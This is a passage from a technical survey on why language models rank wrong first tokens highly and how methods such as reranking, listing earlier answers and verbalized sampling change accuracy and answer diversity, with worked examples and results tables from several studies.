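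Commitment failures made up a growing share of errors as models got larger, and the trend held for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. The number of commitment failures also grew, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest, although total errors fell.

In about 80 percent of these failures, unlike in the Saint Petersburg example, the first token fit the right answer and the model went wrong later, for instance by continuing "Adam" with "Levine" instead of "Smith". Many names begin with a token like "Adam", so a high probability for it is weak evidence that the model was likely to answer "Adam Smith".

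Split spellings are also mainly a problem for small models and for base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In the largest instruction-tuned models, one spelling usually held nearly all of the right answer's probability, but a wrong token had more. When Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of the spellings before choosing, they corrected 5.7 and 6.7 percent of the wrong first tokens in the two largest base models, but only 2.4 and 1.8 percent in the instruction-tuned versions.

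Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning, which makes models more decisive whether they are right or wrong. When a model chose a wrong first token, the average probability of that token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.3 in base models. Instruction tuning explains the confidence of the errors better than their frequency, because commitment failures also became more common in the Llama base models, rising from 18 percent of errors at 1 billion parameters to 40 percent at 70 billion.

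Scoring may also account for part of the trend. The study counted an answer as wrong if it contained none of the accepted names. Under this method, Llama 3.1 70B got 44.7 percent of questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open right. In the tests by Sok and colleagues, where a model judged the answers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 91 percent on TriviaQA and 54 percent on NQ-Open. The prompts differed, but text matching may have rejected some correct answers with unusual wording. Such answers often begin with an accepted first token, so the study would count them as commitment failures. They would also make up a larger share of the apparent errors for a model that makes few real errors.

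### When the model reasons first

The first-token experiments mostly used models that answer immediately, and none of those models has more than 72 billion parameters. In models that reason before answering, the choice that determines the answer may come during the reasoning.

Reasoning removes many errors that come from answering too soon. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, error rates fell to zero on one of the three tasks, to at most 10 percent on another and to at most 30 percent on the third. But in about 95 percent of the errors that GPT-4 still made, its reasoning included a false claim that it rejected in a separate conversation. These errors began with an early mistake in the reasoning instead of a wrong "Yes" or "No".

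On trivia questions, a single chain of thought with greedy decoding helped much less than the correct first token did. Sadi and colleagues tested one reasoning model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found that its final answers still depended on the first fact they stated. Replacing a wrong first fact with the right one reduced the share of answers with later errors from 100 to 42 percent, though this result comes from only 19 answers.

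Models often settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probabilities of possible answers after each reasoning step. The leading answer typically changed several times and then became stable, often within a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance. The earlier steps could still affect the answer, so the model commits later and with more information than when it answers immediately with its first token.

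Other studies find signs of a decision before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal vectors whether it would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the vectors to favour the opposite decision, the model switched in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision. Choosing whether to use a tool is simpler than recalling a name, so the result may not apply to factual questions. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a related failure in one open model, whose reasoning was often sound but whose final answer did not follow from it.

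More reasoning does not necessarily make a model less committed to an early answer on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that wrong final answers to SimpleQA questions first appeared 45.7 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2 percent at high effort. They also recurred more often in the longer reasoning, frequently with invented details. The percentages overstate the change in position because high effort produces longer text. If the reasoning was about 2.7 times as long, the wrong answer appeared after the same number of tokens, and the model spent the additional text elaborating on it.

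## Why do wrong first tokens rank high?

A model may rank a wrong first token high because the token resembles a right one. Peng and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it on requests with many valid answers, such as "Show me some black and white animals". They found that the few top-ranked tokens usually lead to correct answers and that wrong answers come mostly from tokens further down the list. The explanation therefore matters most for sampling and for methods that try many first tokens. It does less to explain why greedy decoding gets a single-answer question wrong.

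### How similar tokens share a high score

A token's score is the dot product of its fixed token vector and the context vector, so two tokens with similar vectors tend to get similar scores whatever the question. If w stands for a token vector, h for the context vector and z for a score, the gap between the tokens "P" and "Q" is:

z_P − z_Q = (w_P − w_Q) · h

The closer the two token vectors are, the smaller this gap tends to be.

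In the animal example, "P" ranks first and leads to "Panda". "Q" ranks fourth and leads to "Quokka", a brown marsupial, and "X" ranks fifth and leads to "Xenopus", a genus of frogs. "Sk", the start of "Skunk", ranks only 43rd. Peng and colleagues attribute the high rank of letters such as "Q" to the similarity between the token vectors of capital letters.

The table shows the effect with invented token vectors and the context vector (1.5, 0.5).

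| Token | Token vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| Q | (1.7, 1.2) | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Sk | (0.5, 2) | 1.75 | 0.09 |

"Q" scores almost as high as "P" only because their vectors are close. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, which gives a model many more ways to form a context vector that favours "P" and not "Q". Experiments are needed to show whether models fail to do this.

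### The cluster test

Peng and colleagues used K-means clustering to sort the token vectors of Llama 3 8B Instruct into 1,024 clusters. One cluster contains the capital letters, another numbers, and a third words of praise such as "beautiful" and "amazing". Other clusters have no obvious logic. One contains "lunch", "lens", "lip", "lobby" and "laptop", which have little in common except their first letter.

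The team then wrote 60 requests, covering 12 broad categories, such as scientists and sports leagues, and four narrower versions of each, such as German scientists. For each request, they took the 100 most probable first tokens and let the model complete each one greedily. GPT-4o judged whether each answer belonged to the category. The researchers checked 600 of its judgments by hand and found that about 95 percent were right.

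The test covers the tokens ranked 11th to 100th. Cluster-mates are the tokens in this range that share a cluster with at least one of the top ten. If resemblance to a top-ten token raises a token's rank without good reason, cluster-mates should rank higher than the other tokens in the range but lead to fewer correct answers.

The results fit this prediction. For sports leagues, 50.12 percent of the cluster-mates led to a correct answer, compared with 60.36 percent of the other tokens. For creatures, the figures were 72.87 and 77.66 percent. Cluster-mates led to correct answers less often in all 12 categories, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The gap ranged from 2.6 points for TV channels to 22.6 for astronomical objects.

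Across the 12 categories, cluster-mates ranked only modestly higher than the other tokens, by an average of about six places within a range of 90. For sports leagues, cluster-mates had an average rank of 54.0, compared with 57.0 for the other tokens. For creatures, the averages were 50.5 and 61.7.

Each category has only 450 tokens, so the difference in accuracy has a standard error of roughly four to five points. Most of the gaps, including the one for creatures, are too small to be convincing on their own. Stronger evidence is that all 12 categories favour the other tokens, which would happen only once in 4,096 tries if there were no real difference. This calculation treats the categories as independent, which is not quite true because they all use the same clusters.

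Peng and colleagues repeated the test in several ways. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the accuracy of the cluster-mates, then that of the other tokens.

| Version of the test | Sports leagues | Creatures | Average gap over 12 categories | Categories with the opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, main test | 50.12 / 60.36 | 72.87 / 77.66 | 7.7 points | 0 |
| Five sampled completions per token | 41.95 / 54.42 | 58.36 / 74.48 | 13.5 points | 0 |
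| New clusters | 57.08 / 55.78 | 71.32 / 78.25 | 8.6 points | 1 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.92 / 47.72 | 44.52 / 62.68 | 5.3 points | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.18 / 67.38 | 55.45 / 67.55 | 19.6 points | 0 |

These repeats address two possible objections to the main test, that it used a small model and that greedy decoding tries only one completion per token. The gap was much larger for Llama 3 70B. Greedy decoding can miss answers because a token like "S" could begin "Skunk", but the model might complete it as "Snake". When the team sampled five completions per token, the gap grew.

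The choice of clusters is a bigger weakness. K-means starts from random positions, and a second run reversed the result for sports leagues. The published group sizes for that run also match those for OLMo in six categories, which is probably a copying error.

GPT-4o's grading mistakes could explain the gap only if it misjudged one group more often than the other. To avoid relying on GPT-4o's grading, the team asked for words that begin with a given letter and checked the first letter automatically. Cluster-mates again did worse, except for "W" and "X". But this test favors the hypothesis, because a request for words that begin with "P" probably puts "P" near the top, and every other letter in its cluster is then wrong by definition.

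All the models in these tests date from 2024, and no later study seems to have repeated the cluster test on newer ones.

### Other explanations for the gap

Tokens with vectors close to those of the top tokens usually score higher for geometric reasons, so the difference in rank alone is not evidence of an error. The evidence is that these tokens lead to fewer correct answers, though their resemblance to the top tokens may not be the reason.

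Wrong first tokens may instead rank high because they are common. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the token vectors of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, through training and found that words with similar frequency ranks gradually moved closer together. A cluster may therefore contain tokens that are common in all kinds of text, which could score high after almost any prompt without being good answers to it.

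When Peng and colleagues asked for infective diseases and tried the top 50 first tokens, the failed completions included "What is…", "It's a…", "You're going…" and "We have…". These are ordinary ways to begin a sentence. They attribute such completions to resemblance between tokens, but they did not compare tokens of equal frequency, so frequency could also explain them.

The format of the prompt may also explain the high rank. The prompts ended with a list number and an opening quotation mark, and the text that follows these usually starts with a capital letter. "Q" may score high because it is a capital, in which case the cause is the prompt and not the fixed token vectors. Peng and colleagues did not test whether moving the vector of "Q" away from that of "P" lowers the rank of "Q", which would help to separate these explanations. They also point to the small gains from a remedy that penalises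 cluster-mates, but small gains would be expected under any of the three explanations.

Resemblance to a correct token can also help. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors of whole words reflect human judgments of similarity, with a correlation of 0.56 in Pythia for pairs of similar words, such as "car" and "truck". If someone asks for vehicles and "car" ranks first, "truck" should also score high.

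Similarity between word pieces is much less informative, since "P" and "Q" share no meaning. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes the same problem in GPT-2, where a token's nearest neighbours often share its characters but not its meaning. The harm probably depends on how often the vocabulary splits answers into pieces.

### What fine-tuning changes

Peng and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions, and found that its token vectors hardly changed. The cosine similarity between a token's old and new vectors was nearly always above 0.99, and the similarities between pairs of tokens stayed almost the same. Fine-tuning therefore changes a model's answers mainly by changing its context vectors, so it might not correct errors that the token vectors cause.

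The researchers conclude that the token vectors settle very early, but comparing two finished models cannot show when this happened. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the grouping of words by meaning was largely in place after about 15 percent of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The vectors continued to move well after that. For example, rare technical nouns later moved closer to their plurals.

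With fixed token vectors, training on one correct token can also raise the scores of similar tokens. Suppose a training step could move the context vector directly. The step that makes the target token more probable is:

change in h = s × (w_target − w_average)

Here s is the size of the step, and w_average is the average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. In the earlier example, a step of size 1 towards "P" raises the score of "P" by 0.34 and that of "Q" by 0.23. It lowers the score of "Sk" by 0.21, although "Skunk" is also a correct answer.

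Peng and colleagues looked for this effect in Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning it on correct tokens from the top ten. Within the original top 100, the total probability of tokens in the same cluster as the training token rose by about one percentage point on average, while the total for correct tokens fell by about one point.

The loss is partly automatic because probabilities add up to 1, so when one token's probability rises, the total for the others must fall. The cluster's gain is more informative, but it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the cluster's total includes the training token. If it does, some of the gain is just the intended effect of training.

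Later research supports the general idea. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that when training raised one token's probability, other tokens' scores tended to rise more the closer their vectors were to that token's, with a correlation of 0.44. But similarity between vectors doesn't prove a link in behaviour, and *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) treats the two as separate claims that need separate evidence.

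### Is the output layer too small?

An older theory attributes the high ranking of wrong first tokens to the size of the output layer, which holds the token vectors. A model calculates many more token scores than there are numbers in its context vector (nearly eight times as many in Llama 3.1 405B), so the scores cannot all vary independently. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that such a layer cannot represent every possible set of probabilities, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

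Two consequences are visible in the invented example. The vector of "Q" is a weighted average of the other two, with 80 percent from "P" and 20 percent from "Sk". Its score is therefore always the same weighted average of their scores:

0.8 × 3.50 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 3.15

An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no context vector can make "Q" the only top-ranked token. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey described this problem in 2020 and called it "stolen probability". Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez reported in 2022 that tokens that can never rank first are possible in theory but rare in practice.

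The other consequence is that "P" and "Sk" can never both outrank "Q", even if "Panda" and "Skunk" are right and every word starting with "Q" is wrong. Chang and McCallum studied this type of problem in 2022. It can arise when the plausible next words fall into unrelated groups, for example because a word in the prompt has two meanings. This explanation is close to the hypothesis of Peng and colleagues, but it concerns what a model cannot represent, whereas they measured how models rank tokens in practice.

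Even with this limit, a model can give the correct top token the right probability. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that vectors of only two numbers are enough for this, however large the vocabulary. For example, the token vectors could be placed around a circle. The model can then put any token first by pointing the context vector at it, and can raise that token's probability by making the context vector longer. But the tokens next to it on the circle will rank second and third, whatever the question. Vectors with more numbers allow much more freedom, but the proof covers only the top token, and Peng and colleagues found the problem in the tokens below it.

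Real text does not seem to need a larger output layer either. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens followed about 84,000 pieces of text in the Pythia models' training data, then fitted an output layer to these counts, with vectors of 2,560 numbers and no other restrictions. The fitted layer matched the counts much better than any of the trained models did, including Pythia 12B. The models could therefore have represented more accurate probabilities than they learned. Izzo notes that the layer was fitted to far fewer cases than a model is trained on, so the result may not hold on a larger scale.

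Izzo also found that the models had particular difficulty with common pieces of text that many different tokens can follow. A request with many valid answers is a similar case, although Izzo tested base models predicting ordinary text.

The output layer may do more harm during training. After each prediction, the training procedure calculates how every token's score should change and passes this correction back through the output layer to the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi measured this in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that the output layer removed 95 to 99 percent of the correction's size. Part of what remained acted as noise on unrelated tokens.

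Godey and Artzi trained a small model on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. The model could easily represent this rule, but it had more trouble learning it as the vocabulary grew. With the largest vocabularies, no learning rate they tried worked properly. Wrong first tokens could therefore rank high because the training signal is too coarse to separate similar tokens, but they did not test this.

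### The effect of splitting text into tokens

How a vocabulary splits words also affects their probability. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more probable a string of characters becomes when it has its own token. Vocabularies favour common strings, so simply comparing strings with and without their own token would be misleading. Common tokenisation methods rank candidate tokens and cut off the list at a fixed length, such as 32,000, so the team compared strings just above and just below the cutoff. These strings are very similar, so a sudden difference in their probability is probably due to whether they have their own token.

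Having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million. A single-token answer may therefore have an advantage over an equally good two-token answer. These models are tiny by current standards, and the effect was no smaller at 850 million parameters than at 340 million, so its size in large models is uncertain. The estimate is also for the whole string, so it does not show that the first piece of a split word ranks too low, since that piece's probability includes the probability of every word that begins with it.

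Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, describe a different problem, which more training data cannot fix. Suppose a language has only the letters A and B, and the vocabulary contains the tokens "A", "B" and "AA". The tokenizer always uses the longest token that fits, so it turns two As in a row into "AA". In the training data, the token "A" is therefore always followed by "B". If a prompt ends in the token "A", a perfectly trained model will predict "B" with certainty, even if the next letter in the language is often another A.

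Lesci and colleagues regard this as a misuse of the tokeniser, not a bias of the model. It can still affect measurements of first tokens, for example when prefilled text stops partway through what would normally be one token.

### Preferences before training

Some token preferences exist before a model has learned anything. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random text to untrained models with random weights. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 ranked first for up to 10.2 percent of inputs. Changing the random weights changed which token this was. The preference was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09 percent of inputs.

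Training removes most of the influence of a model's random starting values. After one pass through a large collection of web text, a small model's internal vectors correlated only weakly with those from before training. The correlation was strong enough to identify which random values the model had started from, but that does not mean those values affect its answers.

Papadimitriou and Prince found that token vectors also keep traces of their random starting values, for all but the 100 most common words. Rare tokens could therefore resemble each other partly by chance, which might explain some of the clusters with no obvious logic. Chance is a poor explanation for "P" and "Q", because Peng and colleagues report that capital letters have similar vectors in different models, and random starting values would not produce the same resemblance each time.

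## How do rephrasing, reranking and repeated queries compare on one task?

Most studies test one remedy on their own choice of questions, so the remedies are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues tested three remedies and a plain method on the same task. Listing the answers already found and asking for different ones was clearly the best. Penalising similar tokens helped a little, and rephrasing made almost no difference on average. The task was to find many valid answers, so the ranking may differ for questions with only one valid answer.

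### The task and the two measures

The researchers reused the requests, model and grading from their cluster test. Each method chose 50 different first tokens for a request such as "Please show me some computer scientists", and the model completed each one greedily. Every completion started from the original prompt, so the methods differed only in which tokens they chose and in what order.

Precision is the share of the 50 answers that are correct. Average precision also rewards a method for putting correct answers early in the list. There are several versions of this measure, but the published scores fit the following formula:

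AP = (P₁c₁ + P₂c₂ + … + P₅₀c₅₀) / R

Here cₖ is 1 if the answer in position k is correct and 0 if it is wrong, Pₖ is the share of correct answers among the first k, and R is the number of correct answers in the list. Suppose a list of five has correct answers in positions 1, 2 and 4. Its precision is 60 percent, and its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92. If the correct answers were in positions 3, 4 and 5 instead, precision would still be 60 percent, but average precision would fall to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.48. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision scores over several requests.

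Neither measure penalises repeated answers. For infective diseases, the plain method's 50 answers include "Tuberculosis" twice and "TB" once. GPT-4o judged each answer separately, so it probably accepted all three. The scores therefore measure how many of the chosen tokens lead to a correct answer, not how many different answers a user would get.

### Four ways to choose 50 tokens

- The plain method takes the 50 most probable first tokens after the original prompt.
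- Rephrasing uses ten rewordings of the request, written by GPT-4o, and takes the five most probable unused tokens from each. For example, "Please show me some sports leagues" becomes "Could you please provide me with a list of sports leagues?"
- Reranking keeps the original prompt but penalises tokens that share a cluster with higher-ranked ones. It adds each token's rank within its cluster to its overall rank, then sorts the tokens by the sum.
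- In-context navigation takes the five most probable tokens, completes them and adds the answers to the prompt as a numbered list. The model then continues the list, and the method takes five new tokens. It does this for ten rounds.

The following table shows how reranking works when the first three tokens belong to one cluster and the next two to another.

| Overall rank | Cluster | Rank within cluster | Sum | New rank |
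|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The third and fourth tokens swap places. The penalty is mild, and it applies to correct and incorrect tokens alike.

### Results

Each cell gives MAP, then precision, in percent. Every category combines five requests, or 250 answers per method.

| Category | Plain | Rephrasing | Reranking | Navigation |
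|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports leagues | 73.82 / 60.40 | 73.78 / 59.60 | 74.82 / 61.00 | 82.23 / 71.60 |
| Astronomical objects | 75.98 / 72.80 | 76.69 / 74.00 | 77.57 / 74.00 | 78.02 / 68.40 |
| Scientists | 69.46 / 62.40 | 72.15 / 62.80 | 70.79 / 63.20 | 79.44 / 76.40 |
| Landmarks | 84.48 / 79.60 | 84.31 / 79.60 | 84.82 / 80.40 | 89.44 / 84.00 |
| Countries | 81.45 / 74.40 | 81.94 / 74.80 | 81.81 / 75.40 | 92.57 / 82.80 |
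| Cities | 91.57 / 85.20 | 92.05 / 85.60 | 92.42 / 85.00 | 96.38 / 93.20 |
| TV channels | 79.56 / 71.20 | 80.87 / 72.00 | 79.86 / 71.20 | 87.70 / 82.80 |
| Restaurants | 88.80 / 81.60 | 89.35 / 81.60 | 89.60 / 83.40 | 93.70 / 84.00 |
| Companies | 87.63 / 82.80 | 86.83 / 81.60 | 88.23 / 84.60 | 97.60 / 94.40 |
| Creatures | 95.73 / 91.00 | 89.59 / 84.80 | 96.19 / 90.80 | 97.60 / 92.00 |
| Diseases | 85.55 / 77.20 | 85.48 / 76.80 | 85.96 / 78.60 | 88.37 / 78.80 |
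| Food | 81.43 / 76.40 | 80.90 / 76.80 | 82.16 / 78.00 | 93.53 / 91.20 |
| Average | 82.96 / 76.25 | 82.83 / 75.83 | 83.69 / 77.13 | 89.72 / 83.30 |

Rephrasing raised MAP in six categories and lowered it in six. The largest change was a loss of 6.1 points on creatures. If all ten rewordings had ranked the tokens in the same order, this method would have returned the plain list, and in most categories its results were close to the plain list's.

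Reranking raised MAP in every category, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Precision rose in nine categories, stayed the same for TV channels and fell by 0.2 points for cities and creatures. Reordering can improve MAP by moving correct tokens up the list, but precision changes only when a token enters or leaves the top 50. One of the precision scores for reranking, 61.00 percent, would mean 152.5 correct answers out of 250, so the researchers may have averaged several runs or used a different number of answers.

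Navigation raised MAP by 1.9 to 12.1 points. It also raised precision in every category except astronomical objects, where precision fell from 72.8 to 68.4 percent, or 11 fewer correct answers out of 250. One of the five requests in that category was for planets. The Solar System has only eight, so the model may have run out of obvious answers, while the plain method could reach the same planet through several first tokens. Peng and colleagues published only the category average, so this explanation is unconfirmed. When they sampled five completions per token instead of completing greedily, navigation raised precision on astronomical objects from 62.8 to 67.8 percent.

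The team repeated the comparison between the plain method and navigation with two other models, on sports leagues, astronomical objects and scientists. Navigation raised MAP by 13 to 16 points for Llama 3 70B and by 1.7 to 7.5 points for OLMo 7B. With the plain method, the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one in all three categories (57.95 against 69.46 on scientists, for example), so a larger model does not necessarily have a better list of alternative first tokens.

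Navigation would be somewhat less safe in ordinary use than the main test suggests. When someone asks a chat model for more answers, the earlier ones stay in the conversation and can affect both how the model begins the next answer and how it completes it. When Peng and colleagues kept the list in the prompt during completion, MAP for sports leagues rose further, from 82.23 to 87.68. For astronomical objects it fell from 78.02 to 74.12, below the plain method. The researchers attribute such losses to wrong answers in the list, which serve as bad examples.

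Navigation also takes more computation, because the model must process a new prompt in every round and finish each round's answers before starting the next. Reranking needs only one pass to choose all 50 tokens.

### Why listing the answers works better than rephrasing

Rephrasing barely moved the context vector, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed close to 1.0. With ten answers in the prompt, the similarity was clearly lower, and the new context vector was also less similar to the token vectors of the original top ten. The researchers did not try a list of unrelated items, so some of this movement may come from the longer prompt.

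The invented example of black and white animals shows why this could help. The context vector (1.5, 0.5) gave "P" a score of 3.50, "Q" 3.15 and "Sk" 1.75. Suppose that listing "Panda" moves the context vector to (0.4, 1.3). The scores become:

- P: 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.3 = 2.10
- Q: 1.7 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 1.3 = 2.24
- Sk: 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.3 = 2.80

"Sk", the start of "Skunk", now ranks first. "Q" was not on the list, but its score fell too, because its vector is close to that of "P". A rewording that barely changes the context vector cannot have this effect.

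In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) traced what happens inside a model when it lists answers. They asked Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct (the model in the main test) for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They studied only cases where all three answers were correct.

In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject, such as the country, to the last position. The feed-forward parts of the network then raise the scores of all three answers, including those already given. From layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the scores of the earlier answers, and the feed-forward parts strengthen this effect. The earlier answers have a large influence on the next one. When Yan and Jia disrupted them with random noise, restoring a single part of the network's original activity could raise the next answer's probability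 by about 0.55.

This supports the idea that a list pushes the model away from answers it has already given. Peng and colleagues propose that the push extends to unrelated tokens with similar vectors, but this result does not show that, because Yan and Jia tracked only the subject and the three correct answers.

### How many tokens to take per round

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of rounds while keeping the total at 50 tokens. The settings range from the plain method, which has a single round, to one where the model adds one answer at a time, much as it would when writing an ordinary list. The table gives MAP for Llama 3 8B, with the 70B model's scores in the last column.

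| Rounds × tokens per round | Sports leagues | Astronomical objects | Scientists | Scientists, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 73.82 | 75.98 | 69.46 | 57.95 |
| 2 × 25 | 74.27 | 76.12 | 71.40 | 61.93 |
| 5 × 10 | 77.29 | 78.73 | 78.57 | 70.89 |
| 10 × 5 | 82.23 | 78.02 | 79.44 | 72.81 |
| 25 × 2 | 78.29 | 78.44 | 82.62 | 72.73 |
| 50 × 1 | 78.88 | 73.23 | 75.19 | 76.28 |

For the smaller model, five tokens per round beat one in all three categories. A likely reason is that the top few tokens are usually all good, so updating the prompt after each one helps little. Updating it every time also lets a wrong answer influence the next choice, whereas with five tokens per round it has no effect until the next round. The researchers did not test this explanation.

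The best number of tokens per round varied by category, and Llama 3 70B did better with one token per round on sports leagues and scientists. Stronger models may be better at extending a list one answer at a time. Five tokens per round is a reasonable compromise for the model in the main test, but not a general rule.

### Whole sentences

The benefit was smaller when the model had to write sentences instead of names. Peng and colleagues asked for film reviews, news and expressions of emotion, and collected 100 sentences per method. They measured variety as the percentage of one- to four-word phrases that were distinct. For emotions, this was 41.39% with repeated sampling, 50.85% with the top first tokens and 53.34% with navigation, so simply varying the first token produced most of the gain. For film reviews, the scores were 58.95%, 61.29% and 64.74%.

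They also trained a classifier on the generated sentences and tested it on real ones, on the theory that more varied examples make better training data. For film reviews, its accuracy was 83.20 percent with sampling, 84.90 percent with top tokens and 86.33 percent with navigation. Under each method, the published accuracy for news is identical to the one for emotions, which is almost certainly a copying error.

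Changing the first token can also leave the rest of a sentence much the same. In five of 20 business news sentences written with navigation, a company's stock price "surged", and only the company and the percentage differ. The plain method also produced five such sentences out of 20.

### Later methods for getting varied answers

Models repeat themselves when asked the same question many times. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this problem to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar text. The team compared 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct and found that raters judged the more typical response more helpful. Typical text may also be clearer, which could explain some of this preference.

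Training on such ratings makes common answers even more common. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the original ones raised to a power:

p(trained) ∝ p(original)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 3, training changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

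Verbalized sampling, the team's remedy, asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. A model's most likely response to a request for one coffee joke is the same joke every time, while its most likely response to a request for five is a list of five different jokes. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked 100 times to name a US state, it chose California 95 times and named only two different states. With verbalized sampling, it chose California five times and named 20 different states.

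Longer lists tend to contain weaker answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models real user requests with many possible answers and collected 50 answers to each. They asked for one answer at a time, two at a time, or as many as the model could produce. A reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scored quality from 1 to 10. The table gives results for a model picked at random for each request.

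| Prompt | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Quality also declined from the start to the end of a list. More capable models did not produce more variety. When asked for all possible answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers with an average quality of 5.0, while OLMo 2 1B, a very small model, gave 42.6 with an average quality of 3.0.

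Other methods introduce variety before the model begins its answer. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes one that samples a short plan at a high temperature, then generates the response at the normal temperature. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) summarises another that uses random strings as a source of variation.

Some methods change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some layers to their state before the later stages of training, which gave a wider range of correct answers while keeping precision high. This also worked when combined with verbalized sampling. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce varied samples on demand, partly so that later reinforcement learning has more than one kind of solution to learn from.

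### Questions with one right answer

Navigation cannot work the same way when only one answer is right. If the model has already given the right answer, asking for a different one can only produce a wrong answer. If the first answer was wrong, the right one may appear later in the list, but someone still has to recognise it.

For mathematics problems, Peng and colleagues therefore asked the model for different ways to solve the problem rather than different answers. The model wrote four chains of thought, each with a different first token, and they took the most common final answer. The software used the earlier solutions only to choose each new first token, then removed them so that the model could not copy their answers.

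| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 74.15% | 79.00% | 53.54% |
| Four sampled solutions | 76.50% | 83.10% | 55.51% |
| Four top first tokens | 77.56% | 84.20% | 57.09% |
| Navigation | 78.09% | 85.10% | 58.66% |

In one problem, a gardener removes 39 beetles on Monday, twice as many on both Tuesday and Wednesday, 48 on Thursday and 57 on Friday. The correct daily average is 60. With the four top first tokens, every solution counted Tuesday and Wednesday as a single day in the total and gave 44.4. With navigation, the first solution made the same mistake, but the other three were correct.

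Such cases were rare. Navigation solved seven more problems than the four top first tokens did out of 1,319 in GSM8K, nine more out of 1,000 in SVAMP and four more out of 254 in AQuA. Differences this small could be due to chance, although all three favour navigation.

*Verbalized Sampling* allows a more direct comparison because it tests similar prompts on both kinds of question. The first set has 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each and uses 100 responses per question. The second has 300 SimpleQA questions with one right answer each and uses five responses per question. The results are averages over eight models for the first set and nine for the second.

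| Prompt | Many valid answers: share found | One right answer: top response correct | One right answer: at least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10% | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Reasoning, then one answer | 8% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| "Another", within one conversation | 51% | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| A list | 64% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| A list with probabilities | 67% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning, then a list with probabilities | 68% | 34.8% | 48.5% |

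Asking for a list increased the share of valid answers found more than sixfold, and also asking for probabilities raised it only slightly further. On SimpleQA, the same change to the prompt raised the share of correct top responses by 0.3 points and the share of questions with at least one correct response by 0.8 points. Having the model reason first helped more on these questions but had no effect on variety.

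## What does rephrasing correct, at use or in training?

Rephrasing can correct errors that come from an ambiguous, garbled or unfamiliar prompt, but it cannot supply a fact the model lacks or remove a bias that appears under every wording. In tests by Peng and colleagues, rephrasing clear requests hardly changed which first tokens ranked highest. Rephrasing helps more with questions a model can misread. Developers can also train models on reworded prompts, which can make answers more consistent without making them correct.

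### Letting the model rewrite the question

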